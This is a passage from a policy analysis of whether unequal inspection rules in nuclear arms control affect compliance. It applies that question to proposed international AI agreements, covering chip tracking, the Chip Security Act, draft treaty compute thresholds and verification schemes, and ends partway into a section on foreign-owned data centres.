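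The conditions have since loosened. Gavito (2026), in *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, links a recent relaxation of export controls on the UAE to the Saudi nuclear deal, and sees both as attempts to support Gulf allies hurt by the conflict with Iran. In both cases, the buyer's strategic value seems to have led to looser conditions.

### Tracking the chips themselves

End-use checks do not scale well because officials cannot visit every data centre and smugglers can resell chips after a visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch did not trace the other 4.5 million, or about 22%, to specific owners, though it attributed 1.12 million of them to China.

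The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to have some way of verifying where their chips are. The most demanding option is for the chip to answer a signal from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

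If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, because otherwise another machine near the server could answer in its place.

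The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

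Physical inspection is another option in the bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved location. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that a buyer could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. This is a good objection, although many routine nuclear inspections also come with a week's notice. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and have a year to impose the requirement.

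In mid-November 2026 this was still a bill, one of three on chip security that senators were considering for the annual defence act. The quoted text covers chips in any foreign country. A data centre in Germany could therefore face audits that an identical one in Texas would not, much as Urenco's Dutch plant has inspection duties that its American plant lacks.

China objected to chip tracking before Congress had passed any legislation on it. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to fit American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors, but Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying them.

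The fear has some basis, since a chip that regularly contacts a foreign server could reveal where a country keeps its computing power, and a later software update might let it do more. But Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning about Nvidia encourages that, so its conduct is consistent with both motives.

### Comply, bargain or build

Buyers tend to accept the seller's terms when they badly want the technology and give up little that they were already using. The UAE met both conditions in 2009 and accepted the American terms, even though companies from several countries were competing to build its reactors. Buyers are even more likely to accept when they have no other supplier. They can bargain better when they have rival sellers to choose from and the seller wants something besides money, as Saudi Arabia did. Building the technology themselves takes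 longest, and only states with a large industrial base can do it well. Brazil built centrifuges, India built reactors, and China is now trying to replace Nvidia's chips.

This last response is the most troublesome for inspectors. A buyer that leaves the market is no longer bound by the contract's inspection terms, and inspectors can visit what it builds at home only if it has separately agreed to admit them. Strict conditions may still be worthwhile if they delay a dangerous programme by a decade, but the supplier can end up knowing less about the country than it did before.

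China could also set conditions on the technology it supplies. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Beijing could attach terms to the export licences. But the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, so Beijing could not use licences to bind buyers who download those models.

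A government that thinks a contract's inspection terms are unfair may still comply if it values the goods more than it dislikes the inspection, but only for as long as that remains true. A power reactor needs new fuel every year or two for decades, so the supplier can repeatedly threaten to withhold it. Chips can run for years without any help from their maker, so after delivery the seller's main leverage is the buyer's desire for the next generation of chips.

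## Does perceived unfairness make states comply less?

Governments have complained about nearly every unequal inspection rule described so far, yet most have kept admitting inspectors. Resentment could still make a state leave a treaty, break rules it has already accepted, or refuse new ones. People often treat evidence about one of these effects as if it settled whether the others occur.

### What the theories predict

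The UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members. This is a legal principle, not a theory of behaviour, but it makes equality the default, so diplomats expect a reason for any departure from it. It still allows unequal treaties, since a sovereign state can consent to one, and the Charter itself gives five states a veto in the Security Council.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that states will tolerate unequal rules as long as the inequality has a principled basis. In the NPT, that basis is that the five nuclear-weapon states will eventually disarm. She expects the arrangement to lose legitimacy if other governments come to see it as permanent.

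In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), the American international lawyer Thomas Franck argued that a rule nobody can enforce still has a "compliance pull" when the states it applies to believe that it came from a proper process and works as it should. The pull is stronger if the rule is clear and treats like cases alike. In later work he added that a fair rule must also distribute benefits and burdens justly. On this view an unequal inspection rule should have a weaker pull, although Franck gives no way to calculate when the pull becomes too weak to make states comply.

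Research on procedural justice supports part of this, at least for individuals. In 1984 the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities were legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed everyday laws, such as those on speeding and littering, regardless of how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether they had been treated fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. If governments are similar, they should care a great deal about having a say and about even-handed inspectors. But governments can negotiate inspection obligations and withdraw from them, which motorists can't do with speed limits.

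Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that breaches usually come from vague texts, weak administration or slow change at home. If they are right, discussion and technical help should work better than punishment, and unfairness should matter little once a state has joined. The theory fits Egypt well, since its atomic energy authority could not keep track of the country's laboratories, but it does not fit Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme.

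Realists think that power and interest determine whether a government obeys an unfair rule. In their view, it will obey if the consequences of refusing are too severe or if it wants what the rule brings, whatever it says about justice. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that high compliance may only mean that a treaty requires little that its members would not have done anyway.

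These theories are hard to separate in practice, because a government can have an interest in being treated as an equal. The most useful cases are those where a state turns down something valuable because it finds the terms unfair.

### Experiments and negotiations

In laboratory experiments, people often reject unfair offers even when they lose money by doing so. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested player would accept any amount, but people reject offers of less than a fifth of the money about half the time.

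In an essay for the Hiroshima Report (2013), Harald Müller, then head of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, relied on findings of this kind to argue that people who feel denied justice become angry and aggressive, and that this can impede cooperation on security. But findings about individual players may not hold for ministries, which decide in groups. In one well-known version of the ultimatum game, groups of three settled for less than individuals did.

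Studies of negotiators are more relevant to this question. Druckman and Wagner review several, including a simulation in which lawyers representing homeowners and contractors reached better agreements when they thought the process was fair. They also cite research finding that peace agreements lasted longer when the negotiators followed principles of equality.

Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman's *Bargaining over Weapons* studied ten bilateral and ten multilateral arms control negotiations. Fair procedure had a strong effect on how effective the bilateral talks were, but not the multilateral ones. Half of the bilateral cases accounted for most of the effect, so the finding depends on about five negotiations. Fair procedure may also come more easily to two governments that already want a deal. Because the NPT is multilateral, the result counts mildly against the view that fairness decides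 whether states comply with it.

Voters seem to care whether international agreements are fair. In survey experiments in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) found more support for climate agreements that shared the costs according to familiar principles of fairness. They also found more support for agreements that cost less. Few voters have any opinion about nuclear safeguards, so public pressure for fairness is probably weaker in arms control.

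### The right to contest a finding

Tyler's research suggests that inspected states should value the chance to answer an accusation. Mangipudi coded 128 arms control agreements and found that such chances to respond have lagged behind inspection powers and compliance burdens. He also found that negotiators have settled for consultations and declarations much more often than they have agreed to demanding inspections.

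The project usefully describes what treaties contain, but it did not measure compliance, so it cannot show that weak recourse makes states comply less. A proper test would compare compliance under agreements with strong and weak recourse, and account for negotiators adding appeal procedures where they already expect trouble.

The coding also misses informal recourse. Brazil, for example, refused the IAEA's demands at Resende and bargained, getting much of what it wanted without using any appeal clause. The agreements also come from the same Uppsala University database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, so the two projects are not independent evidence about how treaties work.

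### Leaving the treaty

States have complained about the NPT since it was created. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, but joined in 1995. *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (Hanson, 2026) reports that some non-nuclear-weapon states have come to regret making the treaty permanent that year. Those states have nevertheless remained in the treaty.

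Only North Korea has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When it announced its withdrawal in 2003, it accused the IAEA of serving a hostile American policy, but it had also hidden nuclear work from inspectors and went on to build bombs. One ambiguous case in more than half a century gives very little support to the idea that unfairness makes states leave.

The others may resent the arrangement and still stay in. Most of them benefit when their neighbours stay in, and leaving would cause alarm. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that a government that threw out its inspectors would reveal its plans to countries that might use sanctions or force to stop it.

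Resentful members have instead protested in a way that does not affect inspections. After the 2015 NPT review conference failed, many concluded that the treaty would not bring disarmament and that they needed another forum. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and more than 70 states have since joined it. Hanson stresses that its supporters saw it as a complement to the NPT rather than a replacement.

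A realist could argue that this protest demanded little of the members, since nearly all of them were already bound not to have nuclear weapons. It did draw pressure from the United States, which wrote in 2020 to governments that had ratified the ban, urging them to withdraw. But the protest has taken nothing away from inspectors, because members must keep their existing safeguards, and it has not removed the inequality that prompted it.

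### Breaking the rules

Statistical studies disagree on whether the NPT restrains its members, which is a separate question from whether they like it. Of 13 earlier studies that CSIS reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The treaty's effect is hard to measure because governments choose whether to join. A country that never wanted the bomb loses nothing by signing, so members would build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each country was to ratify in each year, then comparing members with non-members that otherwise looked very similar. They estimated the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

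Over ten years, if those chances stayed constant, the difference would be large:

non-member: 1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 50%

member: 1 − (1 − 0.0114)¹⁰ ≈ 11%

The matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. There are few cases, and small changes to the date assigned to a secret programme can change the findings.

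The study suggests that a treaty can be unequal, attract decades of complaint and still restrain the states that accept it, but it does not measure perceived fairness. A sense of unfairness may also have kept India from becoming a member in the first place.

The record of violations also suggests that resentment is not a major cause of cheating, since one would otherwise expect more overlap between the states that complain most and the states that cheat. The IAEA's Board has found six states in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Most were hiding work related to weapons. The Board has not found Brazil or Egypt in non-compliance, though both have complained about inequality for decades. Egypt did, however, have its own failures to report.

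### Refusing new duties

Resentment more plausibly matters when states are asked to accept further obligations. Tannenwald argues that non-nuclear-weapon states that support the NPT still resist stronger safeguards, tighter rules on withdrawal and multinational fuel arrangements because they see these proposals as unfair to them, not because they think the proposals would fail. She also argues that complaints about fairness are not just a cover for wanting nuclear weapons, since many of the states that complain are not seeking them.

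That answer is reasonable but may be incomplete, because a state can have other things to protect, such as Brazil's centrifuges and navy. Tannenwald concedes that security and economic interests may play a part, and much of her evidence comes from diplomats' public statements.

Müller's project, which produced the book *Norm Dynamics in Multilateral Arms Control* (2013), offers a comparison of two disputes over export controls and stricter inspection. The dispute among Western states ended with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules and the Additional Protocol, while the one between the West and the Non-Aligned Movement ended in near-deadlock. Müller's explanation in the Hiroshima Report is that Western states disagreed much less with each other about what was just than they did with the Movement. This is plausible, but Western states also had similar industries and, in many cases, American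 protection, either of which could have made agreement easier.

The number of Additional Protocols counts against a strong version of the argument. The protocols impose an unequal duty that states are free to refuse, yet by June 2025 about three-quarters of the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had one in force. The total was about 100 states at the end of 2010 and kept growing while disarmament stalled.

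But they have not agreed to make it compulsory. NPT conferences decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a new rule for everyone, even if most states would accept it for themselves. Unfairness therefore seems to have hindered new common rules more than it has deterred individual states from signing up.

### Would disarmament buy cooperation?

If the complaint is sincere, the five nuclear-weapon states should be able to win support by disarming. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, examined arguments for and against this expectation based on security, the treaty's bargains, norms, domestic politics and psychology. He did not find that either side's arguments always prevail. A state worried about a neighbour without nuclear weapons may not care what the United States does with its arsenal. India, however, cited China's bomb to justify its own.

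Knopf considers fairness the strongest reason to expect a link between disarmament and nonproliferation, and gives the Additional Protocol as an example. He expects the effect to be indirect, in that a failure to disarm may leave other governments less willing to help stop a determined government from seeking a bomb, though disarmament itself may not stop that government. In the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, he calls the likely benefit "modest".

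Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, disagrees, arguing that American nuclear policy explains little once other security, economic and political factors are taken into account. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) found little systematic evidence that nuclear postures and policies affect the spread of nuclear weapons.

Christopher Ford, a former American official, makes the same case with diplomatic evidence in two New Paradigms Forum pieces. *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* observes that proliferation got worse over two decades while the superpowers' arsenals fell steeply. In *The Incoherence of “Disarmament versus Nonproliferation”*, Ford grants that President Barack Obama's 2009 commitment to seeking a world without nuclear weapons may have improved the atmosphere at NPT meetings, but he could find no government that had changed even its stated position as a result.

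Knopf responds to the point about falling arsenals by arguing that other states look for signs that the five nuclear-weapon states intend to give up their weapons eventually, such as American ratification of the nuclear test ban, rather than counting warheads. This is plausible, since a country can scrap thousands of old warheads while planning to keep the rest forever. But it makes the theory harder to test, because the United States has never ratified the ban. Ford's evidence counts against the idea that other states quickly reward promises and cuts, but it is less useful for judging what a firmer commitment would achieve.

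### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document. In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it was occupying at Zaporizhzhia. Diplomats from 130 states tried again in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's UN ambassador, presided.

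The main dispute at the 2026 NPT Review Conference began on the first day, when the United States led a long objection to Iran becoming one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents (Flatoff and Kimball 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Many governments wanted the final document to mention Iran's violation of its safeguards agreement, while Iran wanted it to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on nuclear plants that had been under safeguards.

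Viet circulated a 13-page draft early to leave time for bargaining, and by the end it was down to eight pages. Much of what disappeared was what non-nuclear-weapon states had asked for. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some of the cuts:

- the statement that extending the NPT indefinitely did not mean the five could keep their weapons indefinitely
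- criticism of states that were modernising and expanding their arsenals
- a successor to New START
- a halt to producing fissile material

The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed on much, but Flatoff and Kimball describe them working together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Supporters of the test ban still managed to keep a passage urging the five to ratify it.

Earlier drafts would have required the five to present reports on their own conduct, in interactive sessions, during every review cycle. This was the closest thing the other states had to a right of inspection. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an eyewitness account of the last day, describes a new draft that arrived at midnight. It limited the duty to the next cycle and moved the sessions to a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding civil society and international organisations.

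By then only one paragraph was still in brackets, which usually mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. It ended with the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran, and Iran refused. Viet could have put the draft to the conference and forced somebody to block it in public, but he chose not to.

The American delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the draft and that Iran had held the other members "hostage". Iran's delegate accused the United States, Britain and France of violating their own duty to disarm. The United States then proposed adopting the part on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this proposal, but it also failed because Russia and China objected. The next review conference is in 2031.

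The three consecutive failures of NPT review conferences don't fit very well with the idea of a revolt by the states that carry the burden of inspection. A nuclear-weapon state was on one side of each final deadlock, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each was over a single regional issue. Inequality came closest to being the explicit issue in 2015, because the dispute over the Middle Eastern zone was largely about Israel.

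Elbahtimy provides better evidence of resentment, describing how the weakened draft left many of the NPT's traditional supporters indifferent to whether it passed. Müller had predicted something like this in 2013, warning that inequality destroys solidarity just when members need it to deal with a violation. But about three weeks later the IAEA's Board voted by a wide margin to demand access to Iran's nuclear material, so the aggrieved states had not become generally unwilling to act against a violator.

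After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume others would keep their promises if the five did not. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) still saw divisions in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. But the conference's failure did not change any state's safeguards agreement, and no party has left the NPT over it.

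### Grievance or pretext?

One way to test a complaint is to see what a government does when the inequality it complains about shrinks or disappears.

| What changed | What the complaining states did |
|---|---|
| In 1967 the United States and Britain promised to accept inspection | West Germany, Italy and Japan joined the NPT in the 1970s |
| In 1993 the Chemical Weapons Convention opened with the same rules for all | India joined, but Egypt did not |
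| In 1996 the nuclear test ban opened with the same rules for all | India refused to sign, and Egypt signed but has not ratified |
| In 2008 nuclear suppliers exempted India from their main condition | India opened more reactors to inspection but kept its weapons programme |
| The NPT's two classes of member stayed as they were | Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998 |

The industrial states of the 1960s seem the most sincere in their complaint, since they joined after getting a promise that addressed it. But they also had American protection, so the promise was probably not enough by itself.

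Argentina and Brazil eventually joined the NPT although it was still unequal. By then, their governments had changed and they trusted each other more. Their objection to the treaty may have been sincere, but it was evidently not decisive once they had less reason to want the freedom that staying out gave them.

Pakistan's case shows that a grievance and an interest can support the same policy. According to Tannenwald, Pakistan was irritated by India's exemption and blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. Its delegate called the exemption "discriminatory" and said it would widen the gap between the two countries' stocks. The complaint was reasonable, but Pakistan had worried about India's larger stocks since the 1990s, long before the exemption, and a production ban that bound both countries equally would have left the gap in place. Removing the discrimination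 might not have been enough to change Pakistan's position.

South Korea is a milder case. In 2013 its leaders thought it deeply unfair that the United States let Japan enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel but would not let South Korea do the same. South Korea still signed an agreement with Washington in 2015 that gave it no general right to do either, and it kept its Additional Protocol in force.

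The most revealing test of Brazil's objection would be whether it signs the protocol once offered the disarmament it asks for, but the five nuclear-weapon states have not made that offer. A government in Brazil's position could make its complaint more convincing by stating a specific condition, for example by promising to sign once the United States ratifies the test ban. A government that was only using the inequality as an excuse would find that promise risky, because the United States might one day ratify.

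## Who would be inspected under the AI agreements now proposed?

No international agreement yet provides for inspections of AI data centres, but researchers have proposed several that would. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States and China did not sign.

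Most of the researchers' proposals measure computing power instead of capabilities. Developers create a model in a training run, during which specialised chips adjust its internal numbers over weeks or months. The number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do.

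### A draft treaty run by two powers

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a full draft treaty with these thresholds:

| Activity | What the draft requires |
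|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Nothing |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Declaration and continuous monitoring on site |

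The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chip limit helps enforce the training limits, because a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be impractical for a banned run. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴.

These duties apply to the United States and China as much as to any other country. Since those two have most of the large data centres, they would also receive most of the inspections, which is the reverse of what happens under the NPT.

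The draft distributes power differently, through an Executive Council that would start with only the United States and China as members. Each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body, including lasting changes to the thresholds. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned, and each government would also run its own verification using its intelligence services. The two would interview AI researchers in other countries and place auditors in some organisations there. Other parties would get none of these powers unless the council admitted them as members.

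Any party could still complain about another, which would then have five days to explain itself. A party could also request a challenge inspection, but every council member would have to agree to it. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own suspected sites. Under the CWC, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Inspectors would still monitor the declared American and Chinese data centres, so the veto would matter most for undeclared sites, which are the main reason to have challenge inspections.

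Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that no agreement could work without both countries and that two governments can change the rules faster than a hundred. The council's members would also pay the regular budget. None of this fully explains why each country needs a veto over inspections of itself. Most likely, neither would join without one.

The ban on large training runs would also favour states that already have advanced models. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the owners could keep using them under monitoring. A country that had not trained one before the ban could not do so while it lasted. This rule would work uncomfortably like the NPT's cut-off date, though many of the older models are free for anyone to download.

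Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states that stayed out, though those states could still rent computing power in monitored data centres. Given credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, parties could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and, as a last resort, military strikes. A state that joined and later withdrew would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during a 12-month notice period.

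The draft is therefore a mixed regime, which bases the amount of inspection on a state's activities and any control over the inspectors on its status.

### An "IAEA for AI" and an "NPT for AI"

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two institutions that are easy to confuse. The paper is dated September 2024 but appeared online in July 2025.

The proposed "IAEA for AI", an International AI Agency, would set safety standards for the largest training runs and monitor the companies and data centres involved. It would also promote access to AI, as the IAEA promotes nuclear energy. Several governments were then using 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny of a model. Belfield wants that threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems, and expects international oversight to focus on five to ten companies. On-site inspection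 would come last, and might involve only checking randomly chosen racks of chips for tampering.

The agency's rules would be based on activity, but some states might not join. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, partly because of American hostility to China and fears of Chinese espionage. In that case it could not inspect China, one of the two main frontier AI powers.

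Under the "NPT for AI", or Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced chips and the machinery for them would sell large quantities only to states that the agency had found compliant. This condition resembles the NPT's rule on exports more than the treaty's division of states into two classes. A country that failed could adopt the required rules and try again, whereas India can never qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT because it missed the 1967 deadline.

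Belfield acknowledges that critics might still see an unfair divide, and that large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. I think the bigger inequality is in enforcement. The agreement could cut off a buyer that broke the rules, but cutting off the United States is hard to imagine. Taiwan could in theory refuse to supply American companies with chips, but it depends on American support against China.

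### Proposals that leave the politics open

Other proposals concentrate on how inspection would work. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe states checking one another while also proving their own compliance. Their method has four steps:

1. Equipment in a state's data centre produces a short code for each computation. The code reveals nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone changed them.
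2. The state later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together.
3. The neutral data centre checks that the data match the code, then runs the other side's tests on them.
4. The other side learns only whether the computation followed the rules.

This is close to the reciprocal inspection at Votkinsk and Magna, where each side learned what it needed without entering the other's factory. Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make such a scheme work for data centres. They also assume developers will learn to spread training over many small sites, so inspection would have to reach small data centres too. Negotiators would have to decide whether to exempt older chips and gaming chips. Exempting them would make the agreement much easier to run but leave a lot of AI work outside it.

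*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and it leaves open whether a government or a third party would do the checking. That choice would matter a great deal for fairness, because although anyone can listen to a whistleblower, few countries have intelligence services that could find a hidden data centre in China or the United States.

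The Uppsala proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues calls for a new international organisation, modelled on the CWC's inspectorate, to continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would routinely visit "top-tier" facilities, and could go elsewhere if a state asked or the monitoring detected something unusual. Unusual computing activity could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse a powerful state or its ally. This is a good answer to a problem with the CWC, under which no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. But the proposal leaves the criteria for triggering these inspections to be set later, and whoever set them would largely decide who was inspected.

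The new inspectorate might also struggle to hire. The Uppsala team puts the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that many states jointly set the training threshold. Exceeding it would trigger closer scrutiny, as would missing reports or patterns of chip use that did not match the operator's declarations.

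All the proposals depend partly on technology that is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that nobody has yet built reliable enough versions of tools such as meters inside chips or privacy-protecting verification. Until someone does, inspectors will probably have to spend a lot of time inside data centres.

| Proposal | Type of obligation | Who sets thresholds | Who inspects | Who can contest a finding |
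|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Mixed | The technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | The United States and China, with the technical body | Any party, but the United States and China decide |
| International AI Agency | Activity-based for members | Members, through common standards | The agency | Not specified |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Mixed | The agency and the exporting states | The agency | A refused buyer can comply and seek reassessment |
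| Oxford Martin scheme | Activity-based, with mutual checks | States, by negotiation | States check one another | Left to negotiators |
| Six layers of verification | Activity-based | Left open | A government or a third party | Left open |
| Uppsala inspectorate | Activity-based | Left open | A new international organisation | Left open |

### Four invented states

Even among activity-based rules, who would be inspected depends heavily on the activity and threshold chosen. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that would ban large training runs, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

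Suppose there are four states, with chip holdings measured in H100-equivalents:

| State | AI chips | Owner | Largest training run in the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 6 million | Arden's own companies | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Belmar | 300,000 | A company from Arden | None, as the chips only run finished models |
| Corvia | 4,000 | A national research centre | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Duna | 24 | A university | 10²¹ FLOP |

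Arden and Belmar have clusters of well over 10,000 chips, while Corvia and Duna each have a single cluster. The status rule below copies the NPT by exempting any state that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP before 1 January 2026, which only Arden did.

| Rule | Arden | Belmar | Corvia | Duna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status: inspect every state that is not exempt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip count: inspect clusters above 16 chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
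| Chip count: inspect clusters above 10,000 chips | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Training: inspect runs above 10²² FLOP | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Training: inspect runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No | No | No |

The status rule would require inspections in three states that together have less than 5% of the chips. It would make sense only if the aim were to stop new countries from catching up with Arden.

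The 16-chip rule applies equally to everyone but would be a heavy burden for Duna, whose university would have to accept continuous monitoring of a few servers. Scher and colleagues suggest moving small clusters into larger data centres and letting their owners use them remotely, but Duna has no larger data centre.

A low chip threshold is also hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but that 100 fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive exterior features. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Inspecting each of these sites once would take 50 to 150 years at the CWC inspectorate's recent rate of 200 industry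 visits a year. Many contain no AI chips, but inspectors would need a way to confirm that.

The 10,000-chip rule is much more practical. It covers Belmar, which both training rules miss even though it has 75 times as many chips as Corvia. That gap is serious if the worry is that someone will use an existing model for a huge cyberattack, because Belmar then matters far more than Corvia, but inspectors can leave Belmar alone if the concern is new dangerous models.

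Corvia would fare worst under the actual draft treaty. Its research centre could not repeat its largest training run, even with inspectors present, because the run used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the treaty's limit.

### Cheaper training

Falling costs would change these results within a few years, in two ways.

First, as chips get better, the same budget buys more computation. If Corvia's budget eventually bought four times as many operations, its next large run would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Corvia would then come under the higher training rule, even if Arden had advanced just as much.

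Second, developers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would need far less:

10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The draft treaty assumes that an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, Duna's 24 chips would need 13 years to train a model that takes about 10²⁵ FLOP today, but only about six months after three years of algorithmic progress. The training run would then fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Lowering the threshold enough to cover it would bring inspectors to universities in countries like Duna.

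To avoid this choice, the draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. If progress continued anyway, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

Belfield would instead raise the threshold as the largest models grow. Baker and colleagues also want their definition of large-scale computing to keep pace with the frontier. A rising threshold would spare Corvia and Duna from inspection, but it would eventually let them train models that once required inspection.

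The better approach depends on the agreement's purpose. If governments fear a particular capability, such as help with making biological weapons, the threshold has to fall as developing that capability takes fewer resources. If they mainly fear the unknown abilities of the newest models, the threshold can rise, so a single number cannot serve both purposes for long.

Even during a pause in AI development, an inspection system that was good enough at the start could be too weak or too expensive two years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries to pause frontier AI. As both acquire more computing power, a secret project could reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries only until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half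 as much.

### Foreign-owned data centres

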